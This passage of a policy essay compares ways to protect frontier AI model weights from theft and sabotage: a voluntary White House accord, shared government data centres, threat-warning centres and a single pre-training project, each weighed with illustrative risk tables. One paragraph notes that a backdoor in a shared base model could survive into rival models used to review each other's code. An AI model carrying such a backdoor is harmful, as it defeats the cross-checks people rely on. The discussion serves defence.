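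Compliance checks can also make a lab seem more secure than it is. The CIA network from which the Vault 7 tools were stolen had passed its official checks even though daily security practice was lax. A regulator would need inspectors who know how states attack, and the labs and intelligence agencies are already competing to hire them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord that is much closer to self-regulation. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord as "police yourselves". It is voluntary, though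 it leaves room for federal legislation later.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies accepted the ones reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
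| Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline, and none of these commitments mentions theft or sabotage. A company could treat the protection of its weights as a technical safety control and have the auditor check it, or it could limit the audit to how its models behave. But EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes a June executive order that promised to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries".

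The accord does very little to share costs, because each company pays for its own team and auditor and they share only a timetable. It would do more for security if every auditor checked the protection of weights against the same standard, such as RAND's for SL3. The government could then see which lab was weakest, though the auditors would have to keep that finding from thieves. The audits would still miss some of the places where weights are kept, because Amazon and Microsoft, which both agreed to rent computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, are not among the six companies in the accord.

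### Government-owned data centres

Nevo's plan for government-owned data centres goes further, because labs would share buildings. Its small pilot facilities would run finished models but not pre-train new ones, and engineers would use them to test parts of the SL5 design and train staff. In an emergency, the pilots could also house models that turn out, after training, to be critical to protect.

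The shelter would not help if a thief had already copied the model while the lab was training it elsewhere. Only the full-scale facilities could solve this, and they would come last.

A shared facility lets labs split the costs of a site, such as guards and shielding, which especially helps labs too small to fill a building. It doesn't reduce the cost of checking each lab's software or vetting its researchers. Keeping several labs' models at one site could also make it a more valuable target.

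Whether this recreates a single target depends mainly on how well the labs are separated from each other. Suppose an intruder has a 20 percent chance of getting past a site's outer defences and then a 50 percent chance of getting into each lab's enclave. Each lab then has the same 10 percent risk as before. If all these chances are independent, the results for five labs are as follows.

| Arrangement | At least one theft | Theft from all five |
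|---|---|---|
| Five sites, one lab at each | 41% | 0.001% |
| Two sites, with three labs and two | 30% | 0.1% |
| One site, with separate enclaves | 19% | 0.6% |
| One site, with nothing between the labs | 20% | 20% |

With good walls between the labs, sharing a site halves the chance of a theft, because an intruder has only one set of outer defences to try. Losing everything also remains unlikely. Without those walls, the labs have merged from a thief's point of view. The advantage also depends on the shared site not attracting much heavier attacks. If heavier attacks doubled the chance of getting past the outer defences to 40 percent, the chance of at least one theft would return to 39 percent.

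The labs would still share some staff and equipment. If the same technicians repaired all five labs' machines, a foreign intelligence service could reach every lab by recruiting one technician. Each lab would also need protection from its neighbours, which are its competitors. To limit these risks, each lab could hold its own encryption keys, and the operator could assign separate staff to each hall.

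The shared site is a single target for sabotage, however good its walls are, because all the labs inside need the same power and cooling. Two sites would remove most of this problem while keeping some of the savings. Neither arrangement would prevent the ordinary management failures that let protesters into Y-12, where one contractor maintained the cameras and another supplied the guards. Nevo's facilities would have a government owner, a company operator and several labs as tenants, and they could easily disagree about who should fix a fault.

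### Shared warnings

Labs could also share what they know about attackers. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre to combine information from the government and the AI companies. Hersman is mainly worried about misuse, such as people using AI to develop biological weapons, but a similar centre could warn labs about theft. Nevo proposes that the intelligence agencies issue regular and emergency reports on plans to steal, alter or sabotage AI systems, and give key employees security clearances faster so they can read the reports.

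Labs can share the cost of gathering intelligence, since the same report can go to five of them. Each lab still needs cleared staff to receive the report and engineers who can act on it.

A warning about a completed theft comes too late if all the labs have much the same thing to steal. Warnings about failed attempts are more useful. Suppose a thief tries one technique on five labs in turn, with a 10 percent chance of success at each, and a lab notices half of the failures. If the labs say nothing to one another, the chance of a theft is 41 percent. If the first lab to notice a failure warns the rest, and they all block the technique in time, the chance falls to

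$$0.1\,(1+0.45+0.45^2+0.45^3+0.45^4),$$

or about 18 percent. (The 0.45 is the chance that an attempt fails and nobody notices.) If the thief attacks all five on the same night, the warnings don't help.

Pooling could fail because labs don't report break-ins and weaknesses. OpenAI didn't tell the FBI about its 2023 break-in. Companies may be even more reluctant after June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Hersman calls this a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along, and thinks trust between them is now low. A lab may hesitate to report a weakness to a government that could respond by shutting down its product. It might talk more freely to a centre that wasn't allowed to pass reports to regulators. The centre would itself need very good security, because a list of every lab's unfixed flaws would greatly help a thief.

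### One project that only pre-trains

Labs could also merge only part of their work. A commenter on the forum version of Davidson and Hadshar's essay proposed a single project that would do all the pre-training, test the resulting models for catastrophic risks, and do only the further training those two jobs require. More than five companies would then adapt the models, turn them into products and sell access to them.

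The aim was to limit the project's power, but the arrangement would also affect security. Only one organisation would have to protect pre-training, and no domestic rival could overtake it while it took the time to do so. The companies would never need to learn its pre-training methods, so their staff couldn't leak them. The companies would still develop valuable methods of their own for adapting models.

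The effect on the weights depends on what the project hands over. Suppose the project has a 2 percent risk of theft and gives its best weights to six companies that each have a 10 percent risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

$$1-0.98\times0.9^6,$$

or about 48 percent. That is worse than the 41 percent for five separate labs, even though the project is very secure. The weakest link matters more here than among separate labs, because every company has a copy of the same best model. With separate labs, a thief who chooses an easy target often has to settle for an older or weaker one.

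The project could instead keep the weights and let the companies use them through an interface. A company would send in its training data, and the project would adapt the model and run it. This avoids the extra copies at the companies, but the project would still need less protected servers outside its SL5 enclaves for any model the public used. It would also have to screen the companies' data for attempts to tamper with a model. Davidson and Hadshar's version avoids part of the problem, because the project would share access only to models slightly weaker than its best.

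Older weights would be safer to share. One way Forethought suggests to stop a leading developer from getting too far ahead is to make it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing as its best. (Effective computing accounts for better methods as well as more chips.) If effective computing grows tenfold a year, those weights will be about a year behind. Since Chinese models are usually 6 to 12 months behind American ones, China would gain little by stealing the weights, although a criminal gang might gain more. Products the rivals built on those weights would also be about a year behind.

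Sharing one base model also weakens the check that rival models provide against sabotage. If a bank had one company's model write its code and another's review it, both models would share the same pre-training, and a backdoor in the base model could survive in both. The companies could at least test the base model before they sold it, which would give the project more outside scrutiny than if it did everything itself.

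The arrangement fails if someone else pre-trains a frontier model with worse security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president might be able to prevent this by using the Defense Production Act to control who gets the necessary computing power. It is disputed whether the act could be used this way in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

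### One project, a few protected labs or an open field

The main alternatives to a single project are a few labs that the government protects and an open field in which each lab handles its own security. The next table compares all three using the earlier cost figures and invented risks. The risk of theft or sabotage is 2 percent for the single project, 3 percent for each protected lab, and 10 percent for each lab in the open field. In both cases with several labs, each lab's risk includes a 1 percent chance of a flaw common to all of them.

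| | One project | Two protected labs | Five protected labs | Open field of five labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if most fixed costs are shareable | $20 billion | $22 billion | $28 billion | $68 billion |
| Cost if most are per project | $20 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion | $68 billion |
| Government practice attacks a year | 4 | 8 | 20 | None |
| Chance of at least one theft | 2% | 5% | 11% | 39% |
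| Chance that sabotage stops every lab | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The $68 billion is what the labs in the open field would have to spend to protect themselves fully and separately. In practice they would spend less, so their risk is higher.

On these figures, most of the reduction in theft comes from protecting the labs, and merging them adds a little more. That extra benefit could disappear if a merger attracted more attacks. If the single project faced three and a half times as many independent attempts as it does in the table, its chance of a theft would rise to about 7 percent, which is between the chance for two protected labs and the chance for five. It would have to face about 25 times as many attempts to be as exposed as the open field.

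A commenter on Forethought's essay gave an example in which several labs are less secure than one. If a single project has a 50 percent chance of having its weights stolen, and three labs each have a 33 percent chance because attackers must divide their effort, the chance of at least one theft from the three labs is 70 percent. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the labs share no flaws or warnings, and a 33 percent risk implies that each lab is not very well protected.

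The most doubtful assumption in the table is that each protected lab has a 3 percent risk of theft, especially when there are five labs. The same few agencies would have to run 20 practice attacks a year instead of 8, and might do them badly. If this doubled each lab's risk to 6 percent, the chance of at least one theft from the five would be 24 percent. Two or three protected labs therefore look much safer than five, unless the agencies can find more experts. One contributor to the same discussion thought two projects would probably be better than either one or six, though he or she was considering more than security.

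Protecting only some of the labs doesn't work nearly as well. If the government protects two labs and leaves three others at the frontier with a 10 percent risk each, the chance of at least one theft is about 29 percent, compared with 11 percent if it protects all five. The government would have to protect every lab near the frontier or stop the unprotected ones from getting there. If it stopped all but one lab, it would have a single project without a merger.
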